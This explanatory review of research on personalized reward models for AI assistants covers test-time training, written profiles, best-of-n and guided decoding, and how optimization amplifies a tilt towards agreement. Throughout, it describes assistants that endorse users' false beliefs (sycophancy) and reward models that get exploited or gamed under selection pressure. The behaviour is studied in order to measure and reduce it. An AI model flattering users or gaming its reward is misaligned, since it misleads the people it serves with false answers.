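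For the 10% of PRISM participants it predicted worst, MRM was right only about 38% of the time. Some of this low accuracy is due to chance, because each person has few test pairs and Cai and colleagues identified the worst group from the results. They also note that they measured only how well MRM predicts choices, not the quality of answers produced using its scores, and that a reward learned from narrow feedback may be easier to exploit.

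### Test-time training

Putting past choices in the prompt seems the simplest way to adapt a reward model. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that small models trained to use such examples largely ignore who chose what. Much as Kim and Kim did, they reversed the labels in a user's history, keeping only the cases where this should reverse the user's next choice. When a model's original prediction was correct, reversing the labels changed it only 14% of the time.

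The models did use the examples in some way. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, including them raised one model's accuracy on the training data from about 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising earlier questions. Explicitly telling a model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

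Their alternative is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which turns the past choices into a small change in the reward model itself. In every sixth layer of the network, it updates one matrix, W, for each past choice:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers inside that layer, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. A new answer's score rises if its representation resembles those of chosen answers and falls if it resembles those of rejected ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with one adapted layer, reversing all the labels exactly reverses the effect on the gap between two answers' scores. In the experiments, reversing labels changed the prediction 78% of the time.

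P-TTT used four past choices per user. The table shows its accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller of the two models tested.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback-P, two users | UltraFeedback-P, four users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
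| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT's update needs no separate round of training, so it scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the choices in its prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as one fine-tuned for each user. But all of these users are simulated. P-TTT's largest lead over a single reward model is on the two-user benchmark, where half the task is predicting choices of the less honest answer.

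The update is also the same whatever the user's reason for choosing an answer. Suppose an answer's representation has two numbers, one for brevity and one for agreement with the user, and the woman with a cold picks a short, agreeing answer (1, 1) over a long, disagreeing one (0, 0). If η and the length of v are both 1 in the simplified version, a short false answer that agrees with her (1, 1) gains 2 points and a short correction (1, 0) gains 1. If both of the original answers had made the same claim, the update would have favoured brevity but not agreement.

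### Written profiles and learned vectors

The kind of representation has so far made little difference on choices by real people. The table gives results on PRISM. The researchers prepared the data differently from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Method | What represents the user | Correct predictions | Single reward model in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | Persona and examples | 64.0% | 63.5% |
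| P-GenRM | Three past choices, interpreted in writing | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| VPL, as tested by Cai and colleagues | Latent vector | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| MRM | Two weights | 65.3% | 64.4% |

Users can read and correct a written profile, and developers can move it to another model, whereas a latent vector works only with the decoder trained to interpret it. SynthesizeMe's prompts generally remained useful when one model wrote them and another used them. A profile can also include a preference for honesty. Among SynthesizeMe's Chatbot Arena personas, 73 fell in a cluster about accuracy and precision, compared with 46 in one about clear and concise writing.

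A written profile may state the user's beliefs, as in "likes short, kind answers and distrusts drug companies". A judge model that reads this may predict that the user would prefer an answer against vaccination, even if none of her past choices involved vaccines. A reward model that represents each user with a small latent would have to learn that connection from other users' choices, but a language model has already learned it in pretraining. An assistant that reads the profile before writing an answer has the same information.

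A developer who notices the second half of that sentence can delete it, which is much easier than finding the same belief in 1,024 numbers. But SynthesizeMe's prompt also contains examples of past choices, from which a judge could infer the belief again. P-GenRM has no stored persona to edit, because it writes a new one from the past choices each time. A developer who wants a profile that covers only style would therefore need to filter the past choices as well as the description.

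## From a personal reward to a personal answer

Most of the figures so far measure how often a reward model predicts which of two finished answers a user would choose. But users read the answers an assistant writes for them, and a developer can use the reward model's scores to shape those answers by training the assistant, choosing among its drafts, or steering it word by word. These methods cost very different amounts per user, and a reward model that predicts choices well doesn't always lead to better answers.

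### Training, drafting and steering

The most direct method is to train a separate assistant against each user's reward, but few users provide enough data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one user's choices alone needed more than 500 pairs to reach full accuracy. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), Rezk, Pan and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale, because it is unstable and takes orders of magnitude more computation than steering an existing assistant.

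A developer can instead train one assistant for everyone and give it a representation of the user along with each prompt. Personalized RLHF does this with user embeddings. After training, a personal answer takes about as long to generate as an ordinary one. But one set of weights has to serve every taste, and the developer has to retrain the assistant to change how it responds to users.

Best-of-n leaves the assistant unchanged but requires more computation for each answer. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) timed it on one Nvidia H100 processor. A language model with 4 billion parameters took 1.5 seconds to write a news headline, and a smaller reward model took 0.0023 seconds to score it. Thirty drafts therefore take 45 seconds to write and 0.07 seconds to score. Writing the drafts in parallel shortens the wait, but the service still has to generate thirty headlines to deliver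 one.

Reward-guided decoding writes a single answer and adjusts the choice of words along the way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving each possible token a probability. The version that Rezk and colleagues tested takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r(x, text so far + v, u)

where π is the language model's probability for token v and λ sets how much the user's reward counts. Suppose the woman with a cold asks about antibiotics again, and the language model gives a probability of 60% to starting with "Unfortunately" and 30% to starting with "No". The logarithms are −0.5 and −1.2. If her taste for short answers gives "No" a reward 1 point higher, and λ is 1, then "No" wins by 0.3.

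The reward model has to judge unfinished text here, although developers usually train it on finished answers. An answer that starts with "No" could still run to a page. *PAD* trains one personalized reward model to score individual tokens and reports better results than methods that train the assistant.

| Method | Training for each user | Work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assistant for each user | A reward model and an assistant | One answer |
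| One assistant that receives a representation of the user | Little or none | One answer |
| Best-of-n | The user's reward only | n answers and n scores |
| Reward-guided decoding | The user's reward only | One answer, and k scores for every token |

### PReF's test with human readers

Shenfeld and colleagues used a form of best-of-n to test PReF on people, because they couldn't change GPT-4o's weights. They recruited 28 volunteers (an appendix counts 25), all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a public collection of general instructions. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the person's preference weights. The researchers used the other 15 for the test, without telling the volunteer.

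Volunteers compared GPT-4o's default answer, limited to one paragraph, with a personal answer. PReF picked the personal answer from a large pool of revisions of the default, each written to show random traits such as "concise" or "humorous", by finding the one that best matched the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the personal answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the seven pairs of traits left out what they cared about.

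The test didn't include a revision chosen without regard to the volunteer. Some traits may please nearly everyone, so part of the 67% could come from revising the answer rather than personalizing it. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how much personalization would improve a current assistant's default answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't report whether the revisions kept the original's claims. One pair of traits was "confident" and "uncertain", and a revision can become more confident by dropping a qualification that the reader needed.

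They also compared PReF with the simplest alternative, giving the assistant the instructions that each PRISM participant had written for an AI model. Answers written under these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF's answers after five choices from the user and 80.2% after ten. This is weaker evidence than the test with volunteers, because GPT-4o played the participants and made the choices that PReF learned from, and a language model judged the answers.

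### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues asked whether a developer can use accuracy on preference pairs to decide which reward model should steer an assistant. They proposed a second measure, policy accuracy, which applies the whole formula for guided decoding to two finished answers. The score of an answer is

S(y) = sum over the tokens of y of [ log π(token) + λ r(token, u) ]

and policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the answer the user chose has the higher S.

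The two measures can differ because ordinary accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, while guided decoding also depends on how much higher it is. Suppose λ is 1 and the language model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 4 lower than for the rejected one. A reward model that favours the chosen answer by 0.5 doesn't make up the difference, but one that favours it by 5 does, even though ordinary accuracy counts both models as correct on the pair.

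The table shows some of the results on Reddit TL;DR, where the researchers steered a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. LoRe, like PReF, gives each user weights on shared reward functions.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small separate network per user, averaged over tokens | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
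| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF, modified | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

Only LoRe improved on the language model alone. Across three sizes of language model, the Kendall correlation between performance on pairs and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31. This means the method that did better on pairs also had the higher policy accuracy only about 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are rough because the comparison included only eight methods. The result for PReF is even less certain, because Rezk and colleagues had to change its design to score single answers, and its policy accuracy varied by about 12 points between runs.

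On PRISM, the single reward model was the most accurate on pairs, at 77.9%, while VPL reached 68.4%. In guided decoding the two were about equal, at 64% to 66%. These figures are based on one test pair from each of 139 participants, so the standard error is about 4 points and differences of a few points could be chance.

### Judging the answers themselves

Policy accuracy still measures how a method ranks existing answers. To test new answers, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, which pairs each research paper's abstract with its author's title and a rejected title from a paper with a similar abstract. An assistant writes its own title, and the researchers measure how much it overlaps with the author's using ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words.

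| Method, with a 7-billion-parameter assistant | Accuracy on pairs | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 45.5 |
| Single reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The single model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but the titles received nearly identical scores, which suggests that neither reward model changed the choice of words much. Policy accuracy was no better a guide to quality, and its correlation with ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every assistant size.

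Pref-LaMP is an imperfect test of taste, because a reader can often tell which title belongs to an abstract without knowing anything about its author. That may be why the single reward model is so accurate. Shared words are also a crude measure of whether an author would like a title. But the benchmark lets researchers judge an answer without relying on the reward model that steered it, which matters because the reward models' scores greatly overstated the benefit of guidance. The single reward model scored its own guided titles higher than unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but guidance raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point.

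The best results came from putting eight of the author's past choices in the prompt, selected for their similarity to the new abstract. This needs no training, but it makes every prompt longer. It slightly lowered quality for an assistant with 0.5 billion parameters and clearly helped assistants with 3 billion or more. Larger models may use examples better, and the examples include titles that the author wrote, which an assistant can imitate without working out why the author preferred them. A user who only picks between an assistant's answers provides no examples of their own writing.

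Wen, Lou and colleagues raise the same doubt about ordinary reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, noting that it is unclear how accuracy on held-out pairs relates to the behaviour of the resulting assistant. Ma and colleagues found a somewhat stronger relationship with their own benchmark than with two earlier personalized ones. They used six reward models both to choose among 16 drafts and to train a small assistant, then had a larger model grade the answers against each user's rubric. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated at 0.26 with their ranking by the quality of the chosen drafts, and at 0.37 with their ranking after training. For the two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so even the better benchmark isn't a dependable guide.

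### When more drafts stop helping

Zhang and He studied best-of-n on five personal writing tasks, including LaMP-4, in which a model writes headlines for an author's news articles. They generated the drafts with a language model given examples of the author's past work, and measured each draft's true quality by its ROUGE overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, with what the author wrote.

They first proved a limit for a perfect judge, one that always picks the best of N drafts. The average quality of its pick is at most

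μ + c σ √(ln N)

where μ is the average quality of a draft, σ measures how much drafts vary, and c is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If five drafts give a certain gain over a single one, doubling that gain takes 625. If all the drafts are much alike, σ is small and even a perfect judge can do little.

With an imperfect judge, the gain is roughly c σ √(ln N) multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the user gets half the possible gain. At zero, extra drafts take more compute without improving the chosen answer on average. Below zero, each extra draft makes the chosen answer worse on average.

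Zhang and He's diagnostic splits this correlation into two kinds of failure. In user-level collapse, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything for a particular user, and α is the share of users to whom this happens. In query-level reward hacking, the scores run opposite to true quality for a particular prompt, and β is the share of prompts where this happens. The effective correlation is

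(1 − α) × [ (1 − β) ρ₊ − β |ρ₋| ]

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the good and the bad prompts. For a single reward model on LaMP-4, α was 0.33, β was 0.45, ρ₊ was 0.222 and ρ₋ was −0.214. The result is 0.017, so the model was nearly useless for choosing headlines, whatever the number of drafts. A separate reward model for each author reached 0.093.

Their remedy is to have each author's reward model predict a variance as well as a score. If the model predicts μ and σ² for a draft whose true quality is y, the training penalty is

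½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A draft that the model can't predict well gets a large variance, which shrinks the second term and reduces the draft's influence on training. This makes the model less likely to give everything the same score or learn accidental patterns. On LaMP-4, it lowered α to 0 and β to 0.08, and raised the effective correlation to 0.467. The predicted variance is useful only in training. Zhang and He also tried using it to choose between drafts, for example by avoiding uncertain ones, but none of these rules beat picking the highest score.

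The formula reproduced the measured quality for different numbers of drafts to within about 3% on average. This is only partly a prediction, because the formula's inputs are estimated from true quality scores, and a service that had those scores would not need a reward model.

Zhang and He also tested whether a general language model could judge the drafts. They gave Qwen3-4B a written persona of the author, in the style of SynthesizeMe, and had it compare drafts in pairs. It agreed with the ROUGE ranking 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. In a knockout tournament among 30 drafts, its winners scored 0.157, compared with 0.155 for a random pick. The trained reward model's choices scored 0.179, which is 15.5% higher than random, and it took 0.05 seconds per headline, while the tournament took 1.63.

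The size of that gain is uncertain. Elsewhere Zhang and He report the same 0.179 as a gain of 39.3%, because the random pick there scored about 0.128, probably on a different set of drafts. ROUGE may also underrate the persona judge, since a headline can suit an author's style but share few words with the one the author wrote. But a stronger judge from the GPT family, which scored headlines one at a time, also did badly at recognising the author's real headline, ranking it 12.7th out of 30 on average, compared with 15.5 for guessing.

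The number of drafts worth writing depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. The table shows the quality of the chosen headline when Zhang and He trained on only part of each author's history. A headline picked at random scored about 0.128.

| Share of the author's history | 5 drafts | 10 drafts | 15 drafts | 30 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
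| 25% | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.141 |

In every row, quality stops rising by 15 drafts and is lower at 30. The declines are small enough to be chance, but they fit the theory if the scores are least reliable for the highest-scoring drafts, as Zhang and He suspect. Even the smallest share comes from an unusually long record, because Zhang and He tested only the 20 or 30 authors with the longest histories on each task. They don't claim the method works for new users.

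### Optimization pressure

The same problem affects any method that selects or trains answers for a high score. A reward model's score is the true value of an answer plus an error, so an answer can win because it is good or because its error is high. Suppose value and error vary independently from draft to draft, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the higher-scoring of two drafts is then 0.4 better than a typical draft, and its score is also 0.4 too high. With 30 drafts, both figures rise to about 1.4, so choosing from more drafts improves the answer but increases the error in its score equally.

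Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose the reward model overrates something in one draft in a hundred so much that the draft always wins. With four drafts, the user receives such an answer 4% of the time. This rises to 26% with 30 drafts and 63% with 100. Training an assistant can increase the share of these answers more than selection does. If they score 3 points higher than the others, the formula in the first section implies that training raises their share from 1% to 17% when β is 1, and to 99% when β is 3.

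Developers can stop training before this happens. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how overtrained assistants can repeat nearly identical high-scoring sentences, which is why the study used earlier versions of its models instead of the ones with the highest reward. Combining several reward models also helps, because they don't all make the same errors, but according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), some blind spots remain.

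A personal reward is more prone to error than a shared one because it is learned from one person's few choices. Cai and colleagues warn that it may also exaggerate that person's preferences, as in the empty summaries from Personalized RLHF. PReF partly protected its volunteers from this because it could choose only among paragraphs that a language model had written as sensible answers, none of which would have been empty. But some sensible paragraphs can still agree with the user too readily, and if the personal reward overrates agreement, a larger pool makes it more likely that one of them is chosen.

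## How a taste for a tone becomes a reward for agreement

A user who likes warm answers can end up with an assistant that endorses her mistakes, and this can happen in three ways. Her past choices may not show whether she liked the warmth or the agreement. Choosing drafts that her reward model scores highly, or training the assistant on those scores, can then turn a small error in the model into a frequent fault in the answers. And an assistant that writes warmly may also agree more, even when the reward scores only tone.

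### A history in which warmth and agreement go together

Suppose a reward model describes each answer by two features, warmth and agreement with the user, each either 0 or 1. The woman with a cold has judged a few dozen pairs, and in every one the warm answer also agreed with her. She picked it 88% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the two weights must add to 2. A weight of 2 on warmth and 0 on agreement reproduces that rate, and so does the reverse.

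The user's choices fit equally well with a weight of 2 on warmth, 2 on agreement, or 1 on each, so the penalty on large weights determines the result. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 when all the weight is on one trait and 2 when it is split evenly, so the fit puts 1 on warmth and 1 on agreement.

Now she asks whether antibiotics will cure her cold, and the assistant drafts two warm answers. The reward model gives a score of 2 to the one that says yes and 1 to the one that explains why antibiotics won't work, so it predicts that she will choose the false answer with probability sigmoid(1), or about 73%. It also gives a score of 1 to both a cool answer that endorses her mistake and a warm answer that corrects it, although someone who cared only about warmth would pick the warm one 88% of the time.

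Other people's data don't solve this problem. Their choices may teach the model shared features that separate warmth from agreement, but the model still learns her weights on those features from her own pairs. In Meta Reward Modeling, for instance, each of her pairs would raise both weights by the same amount, whatever their starting values.

This can happen even if the history contains no false answers. Suppose she was right in every past conversation, and the answers she chose were warm, accurate and in agreement with her. The fit then gives each of these three features a weight of two-thirds. The first time she is wrong, a warm endorsement and a warm correction get the same score. The split may be less even, because a model can detect agreement by comparing the answer with the prompt, but detecting accuracy requires knowledge of the facts. If agreement varies twice as much as the other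 two features in the model's representation, it contributes 4/3 to the gap and the others contribute 1/3 each. The endorsement then scores 1 higher than the correction, and the model again predicts a 73% chance that she will prefer it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about preference data in general. A dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels that reward affirmation lead models to confuse empathic support with endorsement. Neither group tested this on a single user's history, which has fewer pairs to break the link between agreement and reward.

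### What selection does to a small tilt

A reward's bias towards agreement does little harm if the assistant rarely writes an answer that endorses the user's mistake. Best-of-n sampling increases the harm, as it does for any error that a reward overrates. If 10% of drafts endorse the mistake and the reward always scores them highest, the chance that the user receives a false answer is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% with one draft, 34% with four and 81% with 16.

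The reward can lead to flattery even if it doesn't favour the error every time. Suppose the drafts' other qualities give them scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and endorsing the error adds 1, as in the warm user's fitted reward. Many corrections then outscore many endorsements, but the user still receives an endorsement 20% of the time with four drafts and 34% of the time with 16.

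### When optimization raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which a reward makes an assistant agree more often with false beliefs. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible answers by whether they endorse it. Their proofs take the reward as given, so they also apply to a reward fitted to one person.

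For training, they start from the ideal result in which each answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(βr). If p is the share of endorsing answers before training, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the endorsing answers and m₀ is its average over the others. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose again that p is 10%, and that every endorsing answer scores 1 and every correction 0. With β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1, so the share rises to 23%. With β = 3 it rises to 69%.

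Users are protected when p is close to zero, because the factor p(1 − p) is then small too. An assistant that is sure of its facts whatever the user believes has such a p, so training has almost nothing to amplify. If p is one in a thousand, training with β = 1 raises it to less than three in a thousand.

When training is gentle, agreement rises if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. The effect of stronger training depends more on the highest scores, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction. All endorsing answers score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5, so corrections average only 0.5. Gentle training (β = 0.1) raises agreement slightly, but under stronger training (β = 1) the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest and agreement falls. If the scores of the two groups were swapped, a few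 flattering answers with very high scores would raise agreement under strong training even though corrections had the higher average reward, and a developer who compared only averages would miss this.

For best-of-n, the change in the share of endorsing answers is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for an endorsing draft and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of drafts that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example where the reward always favours the 10% of drafts that endorse the error, those drafts have values of U between 0.9 and 1, and the formula gives a rise of 71 points with 16 drafts, from 10% to 81%.

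### Where the tilt comes from

Optimization can amplify a tilt in the reward but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the false belief and the other doesn't. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that people prefer the endorsing answer. Their measure of bias is

B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, B equals the gap in average reward between endorsing answers and corrections. Otherwise, the proof guarantees a positive gap only if B exceeds a threshold. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, B must be above 0.33, which corresponds to people choosing the endorsing answer about 58% of the time.

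B can be negative even when the endorsing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose people choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is outrageous. The endorsing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.1, so the reward leans slightly towards correction.

These results assume unlimited data, so the reward model learns what people would choose on every pair, and a tilt towards agreement reflects a real preference for it. The woman's history, however, contains no pair that could show whether she prefers agreement to warmth. Her true B could be zero and the fitted reward would still favour endorsement by 1. A personal reward can therefore tilt towards agreement either because the user likes it or because her history is too narrow to show that she doesn't.

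Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to ask questions based on it and then prefer answers that share it, while an independent judge may recognize the mistake. If the conjecture is right, personalized reward models are especially vulnerable to the bias, because a user's preference history normally consists of her judgments of answers to her own questions.

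One study measured how common the tilt toward agreement is, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and public reward models scored them all. The supportive answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. These were ordinary reward models trained on many people's choices, so averaging over users doesn't remove the tilt.

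They then ran best-of-n on the same questions with a model that had not been trained against a reward. Drawing more drafts increased agreement with the user's error where the tilt favoured agreement and reduced it where the tilt favoured correction, as the theory predicts. Best-of-n with the same reward model can therefore be harmful or protective, depending on the topic.

### A penalty that cancels the tilt

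Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example with scores of 1 and 0, λ is 1, which removes the advantage of endorsing answers and leaves their share at 10%. If the reward already favours corrections, λ is 0 and nothing changes. Of all the ways to stop training from raising agreement, this one provably keeps the assistant closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

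The penalty suits a personal reward because it preserves the user's taste in style. It lowers all endorsing answers equally and leaves corrections unchanged, so the odds between a warm correction and a cool one stay the same. The woman would still get warm answers, but the weight on agreement in her fitted reward would no longer make them false. Since m₁ and m₀ depend on her reward, the developer would have to calculate λ for each user as well as for each prompt.

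The paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which is easier to compute but too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Either version only prevents training from making the assistant endorse the error more often, so an assistant that endorsed it 10% of the time before training will go on doing so.

The harder problem is knowing when to apply the penalty. The developer needs to know that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, but users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them. Shapira and colleagues note that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach an assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer can choose training questions with known answers, but best-of-n would need a reliable judgment on each question as users ask it. Shapira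 and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### Warmth that brings errors with it

Warmth may lead to flattery even without a reward for agreement, if language models have learned from human writing that warm people don't contradict others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by changing only how models were trained to speak.

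Researchers took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer tone while preserving its meaning, content and factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters to write like the warm versions. The training used no reward model or preference data. An automatic measure of warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data, and human raters confirmed that the new answers seemed warmer.

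The warm models had higher error rates than the original models, by 4.9 points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase across tests and models was 7.4 points. The researchers also tested questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the assistant or stated a wrong answer.

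| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference towards the assistant | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, and in one of them the gap for the question alone is 6.8. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but on average only sadness and wrong beliefs produced a gap above 10.

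The table suggests that sycophancy accounts for a minority of the warm models' extra errors. These rise from about 7 points when the user expresses no opinion to 11 when the user states a wrong belief, so the belief induces about 4 of the 11 points. A taste for warmth can thus change what an assistant asserts in ways that a test for agreement would not detect.

Several controls support the conclusion that warmth was the cause. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. The most telling control used the same conversations with answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models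 trained on these had error rates ranging from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Learning a new style therefore needn't reduce accuracy, and a preference for brief, plain answers may be much safer to satisfy than a preference for warm ones.

Still, the experiment can't fully separate style from content. The researchers' idea of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. They compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, so some rewrites may have conceded more than the instructions allowed. The models also date from 2024, and commercial developers usually reward accuracy alongside tone.

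Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When the prompt included a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

A reward that scores only warmth can therefore raise the share of false answers. Suppose half of an assistant's drafts are warm, and 15% of the warm drafts and 5% of the cool ones endorse the user's error, for 10% overall. Best-of-16 will almost certainly select a warm draft, so the user receives an endorsement 15% of the time, even though her reward puts no weight on agreement. This is much less than the 81% in the earlier example, and sampling more drafts won't raise the rate further, because the reward scores warm endorsements and warm corrections alike. Training on the score could do more harm if it also made the warm drafts less accurate, as the tone training did.

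### How much people prefer agreement

A personal reward model learns to favour agreement most directly when its user chooses responses that agree with them. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues expect this to be the normal case. They argue that optimizing personalization for user satisfaction will almost inevitably produce sycophancy, and that only style should be personalized on questions with a verifiable answer. The paper reports no measurements, but data on people's choices partly support its argument.

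Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They first tested its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately, which matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples and the consensus of five experts on 93% of another 99. They then graded examples from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more or less agreeable than the other.

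| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in all three, so most choices offered no evidence either way. The gaps also vary with the kind of claim the user made.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
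|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured validation more when the claim was valid, as a sensible judge would. But Chatbot Arena users favoured the more validating answer by 23 points when their claim about morals or relationships was invalid, a stronger preference than when they were right about a fact. This pattern would teach a reward model to flatter. Even so, the answers people preferred in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to count as inappropriate agreement.

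The difference between the datasets fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to prompts they wrote, while Community Alignment collected many people's judgments on the same prompts. But these two datasets also differ in their subjects, their judges' countries and how the researchers produced the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. HH-RLHF fits the conjecture less well, since its crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests.

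Users also favoured validation more strongly when they seemed unreceptive to disagreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

These averages can hide large differences between judges. HH-RLHF's gap of 10.6 points would be the same if every judge slightly preferred validation, or if a fifth of them had a gap of 53 points and the rest had none. A single reward model would learn a mild preference for validation in both cases. In the second case, a personalized reward model would learn a very strong preference for a fifth of the judges and none for the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the data, so the figures describe the labels, not what a model would learn from them.

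### Supportive criteria in the hands of a judge

Some reward models, such as P-GenRM, use a language model to judge answers against written criteria. A criterion meant to capture a user's taste for a supportive tone can reward agreement if the judge treats "supportive" as "on the user's side".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this effect among 3,602 values that language models express in conversation, such as empathy and social harmony. They chose 20 because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness still rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

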